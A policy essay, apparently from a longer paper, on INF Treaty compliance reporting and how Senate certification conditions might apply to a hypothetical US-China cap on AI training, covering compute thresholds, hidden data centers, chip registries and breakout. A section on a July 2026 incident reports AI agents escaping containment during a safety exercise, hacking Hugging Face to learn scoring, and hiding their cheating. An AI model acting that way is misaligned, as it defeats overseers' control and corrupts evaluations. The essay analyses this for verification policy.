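The Senate approved New START in December 2010, about two years after the tests began. The Obama administration first briefed Congress on its concerns in late 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). The administration raised these concerns with Russia in May 2013 and with NATO allies in January 2014.

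In February 2014 Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether the administration had delayed telling Congress about the missile to avoid affecting the debate on New START. The Senate had approved the treaty with only six votes to spare, so an allegation that Russia was breaking another nuclear treaty might have changed the outcome.

Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, answered the charge before the House Armed Services Committee in late 2015. She said the United States knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile but "simply did not know until later in the test series" that it was ground-launched. Until then, officials had no reason to rule out a sea- or air-launched missile, which the treaty allowed.

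Gottemoeller was defending her own administration, but Coats, who served under President Trump, later described the tests in a way that supports her account. Neither said publicly when analysts recognized the missile as ground-launched. If they recognized it before December 2010, the administration withheld information senators would have wanted before voting, but if they recognized it in 2011, there was little to tell senators before the vote. The intelligence assessments from 2009 and 2010 could settle the question, unlike the dates of the briefings.

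The administration's silence after 2011 is harder to defend. It waited about a year and a half after briefing Congress before raising the missile with Russia. As Ford notes, it said in its public compliance reports of 2012 and 2013 that there had been no INF "issues raised in the intervening period." That may have been true if it referred to issues raised with Russia, but the statute requires the president to identify every compliance question, in unclassified form as far as practicable. The classified versions may have done so, but a senator who read only the public reports would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

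### The finding of July 2014

ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Concludes Russia Violated INF Treaty* (2014) noted that the 2014 report was due in April but came out in late July. President Obama told President Vladimir Putin of the finding in a letter the day before the release, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of violating arms control treaty by testing cruise missile* (2014).

The US State Department concluded that Russia had broken the treaty's rule against having, making or flight-testing a cruise missile of the banned type, but it published almost no evidence. Its published analysis quoted the relevant parts of the treaty and added two sentences about raising the matter with Russia. It did not name the missile or give the dates when Russia had tested it. The statute requires an assessment of the damage to US security and a recommended response. The published analysis included neither,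 though a classified annex may have included them.

The department repeated the finding every year. Reif's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* reports that in June 2015 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work told Congress that the United States would not let Russia gain "a significant military advantage" from the violation. The 2017 report disclosed that the United States had given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies making the missile. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* records that Ford, then a National Security Council official, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 that November.

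Gottemoeller argued in late 2015 that exposing the violation had done some good, because Russia knew the world was watching and had not begun to deploy the missile. Russia began deploying it a year later, so the publicity may have delayed deployment but did not prevent it. By the end of 2018 Russia had several battalions equipped with the missile, yet the core finding in the 2018 report was worded almost the same as in 2014.

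Officials also disagreed about how much the violation mattered. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in early 2017 that it put allies and US forces at greater risk but would not give Russia a "significant military advantage." By October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable." Russia had deployed more missiles by then, and he was also concerned that an unanswered violation would undermine other arms control agreements.

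### What Congress required after the finding

Because the 1988 resolution did not require the president to respond to a violation, Congress added requirements through the annual defense authorization acts. The table shows the main ones.

| Fiscal year | What the act required |
|---|---|
| 2015 | A presidential report within 90 days on the violation, including whether it was a material breach and whether the United States should stay in the treaty if it continued; briefings every six months |
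| 2016 | Notice to Congress about the status of the Russian missile; a Pentagon plan for possible military responses |
| 2018 | Notice from the director of national intelligence within 15 days of determining that a Russian test, deployment or development was inconsistent with the treaty; a program to develop a conventional ground-launched missile of INF range |
| 2019 | A presidential determination on whether Russia was in material breach and whether the treaty's ban still bound the United States under US law |

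President Obama signed the 2015 act on 19 December 2014, so he had until 19 March 2015 to assess whether the violation was a material breach. The act did not require him to find a breach. The House had wanted to declare one itself, but the final text instead said that keeping the treaty in force served US interests.

Another section of the same act covers violations that the annual report missed. If the defense secretary has substantial reason to suspect a serious new violation, he must notify the president, who refers it to the State Department. The secretary of state then has 60 days to send Congress an assessment. A rule like this might have brought the Russian missile to Congress's attention earlier, but only if the defense secretary had considered the evidence strong enough.

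In 2017 the House went further with a version of the 2018 act that would have ended the treaty's force in US law if the president determined that Russia had tested, produced or kept a banned missile. The final act dropped this language but kept the new missile program, which could begin with research because the treaty did not ban research.

For 2019, Congress required a determination of whether Russia had materially breached the treaty and stated its view that the United States was legally entitled to suspend it. The House version had made that view a statement of policy, but the final version called it only the "sense of Congress." The Congressional Research Service interprets the change as leaving the decision to the president.

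Congress used ordinary laws to impose several duties that the Senate had left out of the 1988 resolution. Congress could pass these laws after the violation came to light, whereas the Senate had to write its conditions before anyone knew what Russia would do. But the House and the president also had to agree to the laws.

### Russia's denials and counter-accusations

American officials raised the 9M729 missile with Russia more than 30 times from 2013, according to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The department said Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed. After the United States named it publicly, Russia acknowledged the missile but insisted that it was legal.

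Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said in November 2018 that the 9M729 was an improved version of a missile used with Russia's short-range Iskander system. He said it had flown less than 480 kilometers in a test at its maximum range in September 2017. On 23 January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military officers and reporters. Russia said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the older model because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system, not because it flew farther.

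None of this disproved the American charge. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, so neither one short test nor an empty canister showed that the missile complied. But the United States had not published the flight data behind its claim, so outsiders had to rely on its intelligence. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment." NATO foreign ministers fully endorsed the American finding in December.

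Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty in three ways:

- The United States used rockets with similar ranges as targets in missile defense tests. American officials replied that the treaty allowed older booster stages for research and that the targets had never carried weapons.
- American armed drones, Russia said, met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States answered that a drone returns to base after dropping its weapons and can fly again.
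- The missile defense site in Romania used Mk-41 launchers, which on ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States said the land version was a different launcher, without the software and equipment needed to fire them.

The complaint about Romania was the most serious because other countries could not easily check the American answer. They could see that the launcher resembled the naval version, but they could not see its software. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the launchers did not meet the treaty's definition, because they had never launched a ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty did not require visible differences between the two versions, but the Service suggested that extra steps to reassure Russia might be politically useful.

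Russia pressed these complaints harder after the 2014 finding, but not all of them were new. The two governments had argued about target missiles in 2001. Even if one of the complaints had been valid, Russia's own missile would still have been illegal. But the complaints could have been the basis for an agreement to allow more inspections in both countries.

According to press reports, Russia offered in Geneva on 15 January 2019 to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range, if the United States demonstrated that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and their supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, who had succeeded Gottemoeller, said that inspecting a missile could not confirm how far it could fly.

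Thompson had a point, since a display might not reveal the missile's fuel capacity or how it performed in flight. Still, the United States could have asked for fuller access or test data before rejecting the idea. Russia probably would not have agreed, given how long it had denied the missile's existence.

### Suspension and the treaty's end

The Trump administration reviewed the treaty in 2017 and at first decided to keep it. That December it announced diplomatic and economic measures and research on a new American missile, all intended to bring Russia back into compliance. A senior State Department official called the treaty "a pillar of international security and stability." The two governments met that month in the treaty's Special Verification Commission, as they had in November 2016, but neither meeting resolved the dispute.

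On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach on 4 December and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation the same day. The treaty required six months' notice, so it ended on 2 August.

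Suspension and withdrawal had different legal grounds. The United States could suspend its obligations because Russia had materially breached the treaty. To withdraw, a party had to decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had put its "supreme interests" at risk. Those events did not have to be violations by the other side, so a buildup of Chinese missiles could arguably have qualified.

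In November 2018, Jeff Merkley, Elizabeth Warren and several other senators introduced a bill to withhold money for a new INF-range missile until the administration met several conditions, including identifying an ally willing to host it. But the withdrawal went ahead on schedule.

### The dispute over the 2019 report

The statutory report was due that April, while the six-month notice was running. The State Department published a 12-page version, down from 45 pages the previous year. It omitted the department's assessments of Russian compliance with both the INF Treaty and New START, even though the report was the obvious place to explain the case against Russia.

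Landay and Mohammed (2019), in *Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report*, wrote that some intelligence and State Department officials believed the report slanted its treatment of Iran to support the administration's policy. The report had five paragraphs of "country concerns" in place of detailed assessments of several countries' nuclear compliance. The paragraphs suggested that Iran might plan to resume a weapons program but did not mention the intelligence agencies' judgement that Iran had ended the program in 2003.

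Two sources told the reporters that Yleem Poblete, the assistant secretary in charge of drafting, had tried to include news stories and opinion pieces. A former official blamed much of the trouble on a poor first draft. The department said it had met the legal deadline and would release a longer version after reviewing what it could declassify.

On 16 May the Democratic chairmen of the House committees on foreign affairs, intelligence and armed services wrote to Pompeo and argued that the short report broke the statute (U.S. Congress, 2019). They noted that dozens of paragraphs in the classified annex were marked unclassified, and that the department had published similar material in earlier years. They asked for a briefing and documents by 23 May. The department missed that deadline, according to Reuters' *US State Department misses deadline to explain Iran arms control report* (2019).

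The department released the longer version on 22 August, with more background on the 9M729, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. Critics now made the opposite complaint about Iran. Officials said the department had removed intelligence about Iranian attempts to buy items for nuclear weapons and submarines, according to *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence* (Rosen, 2019). The department had given the drafting to a different bureau after the earlier controversy.

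These accusations don't necessarily conflict, since one set of officials could have exaggerated a draft and another could have cut too much from it. Most came from anonymous sources, and outsiders would need the successive drafts and underlying intelligence to judge them. The chairmen's complaint about Russia is easier to check, because anyone could see that the assessments were missing. The department published the full report 20 days after the INF Treaty ended.

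The administration was making its case against Russia loudly elsewhere, so the omission probably wasn't an attempt to hide it. But the statute exists partly so that Congress does not have to depend on speeches and fact sheets. In 2020, the department again published only a summary by the deadline.

### Why the United States withdrew

Of the explanations for the US withdrawal, Russia's violation has the most public evidence. American administrations of both parties made the same accusation, NATO eventually endorsed it, and Pompeo offered to keep the treaty if Russia complied. The timing also fits reasonably well. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, the Trump administration spent a year reviewing its options, and its new strategy had produced no result by October 2018.

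But Trump also cited China, which had never joined the treaty and was expanding its force of intermediate-range missiles, while the United States could not deploy any on land. This helps explain why he announced the withdrawal before Pompeo gave Russia its 60 days. Russia did not destroy all its 9M729 missiles, but if China was the main reason for leaving, the administration might have withdrawn even if Russia had done so.

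The records of the 2017 review and the October 2018 decision could show whether Russia's violation or concern about China mattered more. If military planners were already asking for missiles in Asia before 2018, and officials had decided to leave whatever Russia did, that would support the China explanation. A serious plan to stay in the treaty once Russia complied would suggest that the violation mattered more. NATO said in June 2019 that it did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, but this does not settle the question because the statement did not rule out conventional ones.

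The yearly findings may also have added pressure. The statute required the State Department to keep reporting the violation until it was resolved, and an administration that kept reporting it without responding would have looked weak. Each report also gave Congress another occasion to demand action. Congress first demanded a report and briefings, in the 2015 act, then a new missile program, and then a determination on material breach.

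The United States has stayed in other treaties despite repeated findings of violation. It remained in the Chemical Weapons Convention after certifying Russia in noncompliance in 2018, and in New START until that treaty expired in 2026. Leaving the Convention would have meant losing influence over an international organization, and leaving New START would have meant losing a legal limit on Russian warheads. Leaving the INF Treaty, by contrast, allowed the United States to build missiles that the president wanted and Congress had already begun to fund.

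Messages between officials could show whether the annual findings or Congress's demands affected the timing in 2018. Without those messages, the most likely explanation is that the violation gave the administration a legal and diplomatic case for leaving, while China made the treaty less valuable to the United States. The annual findings kept the dispute before Congress, but they did not require any president to withdraw.

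## Certification and reporting conditions for an agreement on AI

The Senate wrote its compliance conditions for arms control treaties, which mostly limit weapons that governments own. Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, and the United States and China have only begun to discuss the risks those systems pose.

### AI diplomacy in late 2026

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each side announced the dialogue under a different name because the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence," according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

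Seventeen Democratic senators urged President Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced AI systems and to consider a mutual pause in their development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. At the meeting Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said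 the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

These are political understandings, and no AI treaty appears to be before the Senate. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in 2024, but that convention does not cap AI training or provide for inspections.

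The Trump administration has also relied on voluntary promises at home. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. It says each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord with the agreements the US government negotiates to reduce security risks from foreign investment, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

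A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would direct the government to pursue international agreements against superintelligence (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill was still in committee in early November (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026).

Technical researchers have studied how to verify an AI agreement, but they have mostly not studied the role of legislatures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sets aside what should trigger a response to a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, does not focus on institutions. The rest of this discussion is therefore analysis that applies the Senate's past practice to a hypothetical treaty.

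### A cap on training, with three conditions

A developer trains an AI model by running calculations on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The total number of calculations, or operations, roughly indicates how capable the model will be, and several proposed agreements would limit that number. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

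Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that bans any training run of more than 5 × 10^26 operations. They agree to register their AI chips and admit each other's inspectors. The Senate could start with a monitoring certification modeled on condition 2 of New START:

> Before the treaty enters into force, and by January 31 of each following year, the President shall certify that national technical means and the treaty's verification measures together ensure effective monitoring of the limit and warning of a violation before the prohibited run is complete.

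A yearly compliance report could follow New START's condition 10, but cover companies and the United States too:

> By January 31 of each year, the President shall certify that each party, and each company under its jurisdiction, complied with the treaty in the previous year, or shall describe any noncompliance in detail and state who was responsible.

The noncompliance clause could set deadlines in days and include a trigger that does not depend on the president's judgement:

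> If a party refuses an inspection or disables monitoring equipment for more than 7 days, or if the President determines that a prohibited run has begun, the President shall consult the Senate within 5 days, seek an immediate meeting with that party, and report within 30 days on whether the United States should remain in the treaty.

### How many chips a violation takes

The number of chips needed for a training run is:

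chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

A chip about as fast as Nvidia's H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second. If the developer achieves 40% of that speed and trains for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would then need about 145,000 chips, which would draw about 200 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each.

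Published figures support the power assumption. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which would put this run at about 190 megawatts.

A lower cap would be much harder to monitor, because a run of 10^25 operations needs only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts. The bill's pause on AI development would apply at that threshold, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026).

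Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The table assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Its last column also accounts for better chips, using Scher and Thiergart's estimate that performance per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

| Years after the treaty | Operations for the same result | Chips at today's speed | Power with today's chips | Power with better chips |
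|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 203 MW | 203 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 48,000 | 68 MW | 42 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 23 MW | 9 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 8 MW | 2 MW |

The treaty limits the number of operations in a run, so a smaller run would remain legal even if better algorithms made the resulting model more capable. After two years, a company could use a ninth of the permitted operations and still produce the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent. The president could truthfully certify that the United States would detect a run above 5 × 10^26 operations, but the certification would have lost most of its value.

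The parties could lower the cap each year to keep up. The certification would then cover the runs that matter, but the president would find it harder to sign. After two years, he would be looking for a site that draws 9 megawatts instead of one that draws 200. Each reduction would also change what the treaty requires, and senators might insist on approving it.

Another option is to slow improvements in algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such a ban. But the president would then have to certify compliance with the research ban as well, and researchers can test many ideas with far fewer chips than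 a full training run needs.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed amount of computing power. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. If so, the Senate should probably not expect a certification written in the treaty's first year to mean the same thing in its fifth.

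### Finding hidden data centers

According to Baker and colleagues, verification requires the inspecting country to check both that the other side is using its declared chips as it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. A violator will exploit whichever check is weaker, so strong monitoring of declared data centers cannot make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

Satellite images can reveal large data centers by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt data center, enough for about 10,000 H100s, fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or chillers that would look odd on a building that small. In the one study they rely on, a program for classifying satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in the sample, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better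 than a program built for open research.

Below 10 megawatts, data centers quickly become harder to identify as they get smaller. A data center with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container. A government could divide the 203-megawatt run among 21 sites of just under 10 megawatts each. It would have to coordinate training across all the sites, but Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at this.

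Governments can also hide larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that researchers had not seriously investigated whether anyone could detect data centers hidden underwater.

At the original cap, a hidden site with 10,000 chips poses little danger because it would need about four years to complete a prohibited run. After two years of better algorithms, the site could get the same result in about 160 days.

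Electricity records are of limited use because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, as data centers do. American officials would also need Chinese utilities to share their records and would have to trust that they were accurate.

### Counting chips and watching how companies use them

A chip registry looks more promising because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC manufactures almost all the processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track new chips from the factory to a monitored data center.

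Chips already sold are harder to track. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for. The 145,000 chips in the example would be about a seventh of that million.

Random checks work well for chips that are in a registry. Suppose China registered a million chips and secretly moved 145,000 of them to a hidden site. Inspectors who asked to see 15 registered chips at random would have a 90% chance of picking at least one that was missing. If China had moved only 2,900, they would have to check about 800 for the same chance. Either number is manageable, but the checks can't detect chips that China never registered.

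Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are doing. One option is for security features inside each chip to produce a signed record of its work. Baker and colleagues consider current versions too weak to rely on, partly because small teams have repeatedly broken similar protections. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

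The alternative is to attach separate devices that record a chip's power use or the data it exchanges with other chips. Governments can add these to chips already in use, but precise monitoring might take one device per chip, which could mean millions. Using one per server rack would require far fewer devices but lead to larger errors.

Whistleblowers can report violations without new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini credited 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. At 0.1% each, it would be 25%. A government running a secret project would pick loyal people and watch them closely, so the lower estimate may be more realistic. Such a project may also need fewer people as AI systems do more of the engineering.

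| Method | Estimate of readiness |
|---|---|
| Satellites | Reliable above about 10 MW, with detection much harder below that (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Power monitoring | Can spot a 10 MW load, but cannot tell from its size whether it is for AI (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Chip registry | Technically feasible for new chips; existing chips remain a gap (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Features inside chips | Probably possible to circumvent until research advances (Baker and colleagues) |
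| Devices attached to chips | Probably possible to circumvent until research advances (Baker and colleagues) |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready to set up, but of uncertain effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |
| Human intelligence | Available in less than a year (Scher and Thiergart) |

Inspections are also "currently deployable," according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper cites earlier research that judged that the most demanding level of AI audit, with continuous monitoring designed to detect deception, was not yet feasible.

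In the treaty's first year, a president could probably certify that the United States would detect a 200-megawatt training run at a single, unconcealed site, but he could not honestly certify that it would detect one that China had hidden or divided among 21 sites. The president would have to judge whether this capability amounts to "effective monitoring", based partly on how likely he thinks China is to hide or divide a run.

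Paul Nitze's definition of effective verification requires the United States to deny a violator the benefit of the violation. The Soviet Union could destroy an illegal missile after the Americans found it, but a finished AI model is a file that a government can copy and hide. Detection therefore probably has to come before training ends. The draft certification requires warning before then, which makes it harder to sign.

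### Evidence in private hands

The US government could count its own missiles for the annual New START report, but to report on American compliance with a cap on AI training, it would have to ask companies what they had trained, on which chips and for how long.

A Senate condition binds the president, not companies such as OpenAI or Google. Unless Congress passed a law requiring companies to keep these records and hand them over, the president might have to certify American compliance from voluntary corporate disclosures he cannot check, while relying on intelligence to certify China's. The White House accord would not help much, since it does not oblige the companies to carry out even the audits it recommends.

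Baker and colleagues would require companies to declare their trained models, data and code. Companies would have good reason to resist, because these are among their most valuable secrets. The researchers suggest testing this material on computers that both sides have secured and that can release only a small amount of information, such as whether a model passed. This would protect the secrets better than letting foreign inspectors read the files, but developers have yet to build or stress-test much of the necessary technology. Inspectors would also face the constitutional limits on searching American firms that the Senate addressed in the chemical weapons resolution.

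The draft report has to state who was responsible for a violation. If a Chinese company exceeded the cap, American officials would have to determine whether the Chinese government ordered it, allowed it or didn't know about it. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations they could be expected to notice. A government that reported promptly would probably not be complicit, and one that kept quiet would come under suspicion.

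This rule would give the president something to observe, although a government could abuse it by ordering a violation and then reporting the company. It also depends on officials being able to tell what a company's chips are doing. A government with weak oversight might fail to report a violation it never heard about, and the United States would then be wrong to report that it was complicit.

### Promises about how AI behaves

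The statements from Shenzhen concern behavior, which is much harder to certify than the quantity in the draft conditions. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but governments have not agreed on how to measure control. A commander who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision, but another government might not consider that human control.

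A president could easily certify that US policy requires human involvement, but to certify that China follows the same rule, the president would need to know how China's command systems work. China would be very unlikely to reveal this, and the United States would be just as reluctant to reveal how its own systems work.

The parties could agree on tests instead. A treaty might require every advanced model to score below a certain level on a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. But Baker and colleagues point out that a model can meet a technical limit without achieving the policy's purpose. Companies that know the questions in advance may also find ways to pass without making the model safer. If the questions are withheld, companies may suspect that the tests are unfair or are being used to extract secrets.

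If the Senate wanted a yearly report on how AI systems behave, it could ask for test results and an account of how testers obtained them, which the president could supply honestly. A certification that Chinese AI systems are "under human control" would give senators little information about the systems, since it would largely reflect the president's willingness to sign.

### Breakout between yearly reports

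Under New START, a country that wanted to deploy many more warheads would have had to move them to its bases and load them onto missiles. Under a training cap, both countries would keep large numbers of chips for permitted work, such as running existing AI models for customers. A government could exceed the cap just by reassigning those chips to training.

The time a prohibited run takes depends on how many chips a party reassigns to it. At the same speed and efficiency, 145,000 chips would complete the run in 100 days, 500,000 in 29 days and a million in about two weeks. Managing so many chips might lower their efficiency and lengthen the run, but it would still usually finish well before the next yearly report. A run that began on 1 February could end by mid-February, and the report describing it would not be due until the following January.

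Yearly reports would still be useful for slower problems, such as a registry that becomes less accurate. For breakout, the treaty would need continuous monitoring and daily or weekly notices, and the draft noncompliance clause would need the 7-day trigger. If China refused an inspection or disabled equipment, the president would have to consult senators within 12 days. A million-chip run that started on the day of the refusal would be nearly finished by then.

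The Senate could shorten the 7 days, but equipment also fails by accident. If one in ten thousand monitoring devices failed each week and the two countries had a million between them, officials would have 100 failures to explain every week. If each one triggered the clause, senators would have trouble recognizing the failure that mattered. The clause could instead apply only when a party disables enough devices to hide a large run, but if the resolution stated that number, a violator would know how many it could disable without triggering the clause.

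Baker and colleagues suggest that when evidence is ambiguous, inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand closer monitoring and finally require a temporary pause at the suspected data center. A pause would be the most useful response to breakout because it stops the training run while the governments argue. Missile treaties had little need for pauses, since extra warheads do not become more capable during a dispute. But a Senate condition can only require the president to request a pause, so the treaty itself would have to oblige China to accept one.

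### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents were seeking answers for an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the exercise was scored.

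The hypothetical cap would not have covered the incident, because the agents did not carry out a prohibited training run. But the incident would have violated a rule that AI must always remain under human control, even though OpenAI had told the agents not to do what they did.

The Senate's strict compliance standard for chemical weapons judges countries by their performance, not their intentions. Applied to AI, it would put the United States in violation because of an act by AI agents that neither the government nor the company had ordered. A senator who asked about effective verification would care more about how much harm the agents did and whether anyone noticed in time to stop them.

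A yearly report based on company statements could be wrong without anyone having lied, because a company may not know right away what its systems have done. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. For about a week, OpenAI could have told the government in good faith that its systems were following the rules.

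In its chemical weapons reports, the State Department praised Denmark for disclosing what its own factory had made, which offers a precedent for handling unintended violations. A compliance report on AI could distinguish between a government that orders a violation, a company that ignores the rules, and a company that loses control of a system and promptly reports it. If the report treated all three alike, companies and governments would have a reason to conceal their accidents.

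The draft report raises the question of who was responsible, which is not obvious in this case. OpenAI built the agents and ran the exercise, so it could be responsible for poor containment even though it did not intend the attack. The US government could be responsible if it had promised to supervise such exercises and failed to. The condition would need to specify which of these failures counts as US noncompliance.

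A reporting condition should also specify when the period for reporting an accident begins. If it begins when the accident happens, OpenAI could have missed a three-day deadline before knowing it had anything to report. If it begins when the company discovers the accident, the company has less reason to look closely for accidents. The Senate could reduce that problem by requiring the president to report on how well each company monitors its systems.

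The US-China incident channel is better suited to this kind of event than a yearly report. The two governments could use it within hours, without either having to accuse the other. Senators could add a condition requiring the president to tell the relevant committees whenever either country sends a warning. That would give the committees timely information, though China might send fewer warnings if it expected Congress to make them public.

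### Whether the conditions would help

The best argument for the monitoring certification is that it would push a president who wanted a treaty to seek funding for verification. Baker and colleagues report that funders gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one type of monitoring hardware and announced another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. By comparison, replacing 4 million H100s that lack adequate security would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Governments probably won't spend anything close to that on a treaty that might never exist, but a president who could not ratify without a certification would have a reason to ask Congress to fund more research, trial programs and independent attempts to defeat the equipment.

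Reagan obtained stronger verification by delaying ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, but the United States was already observing that treaty's limit. AI companies have no such limit and would keep training larger models during a similar delay.

Requiring a certification that no president could honestly sign would block the agreement. Baker and colleagues expect that both kinds of hardware monitoring could be circumvented until research advances, and they do not say how long that will take. Senators who opposed any limit on American AI could support the toughest possible certification and say they were only insisting on verification.

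Requiring the president to certify that monitoring works before the treaty takes effect might also block the access that better verification needs. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for technology that is not yet available, but those inspections would begin only when the treaty took effect. The Senate could avoid this problem by requiring the first certification a year after that, but the United States would then be bound before it knew whether the inspections were adequate.

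Even after a successful start, the yearly renewal could destabilize the agreement. If the parties kept lowering the cap, better algorithms could make monitoring inadequate even if China did not cheat. The president would then have to stretch the meaning of "effective" or admit that he could no longer certify. That admission could persuade each government that the other was about to break out, which either could do in weeks. Supporters of the certification could reply that the danger would exist whether or not the president admitted it, and that senators should know about it.

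The Senate could reduce this problem by requiring the president to report the smallest prohibited training run that the United States has a 90% chance of detecting before completion, and to explain any change from the previous year. The president could answer honestly even when monitoring was weak, and senators could see whether it was keeping up with the technology. The number would have to be classified because a violator could use it to decide how small a run to attempt.

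Some senators would reject this version because it would let a treaty take effect with weak monitoring. They could set a minimum standard for monitoring, for instance by barring the treaty from entering into force unless the United States could detect a run at the cap itself. A president who needs 67 votes may have to accept this, so the negotiators would have reason to choose a cap that US agencies can already monitor, even if a lower one would be safer.
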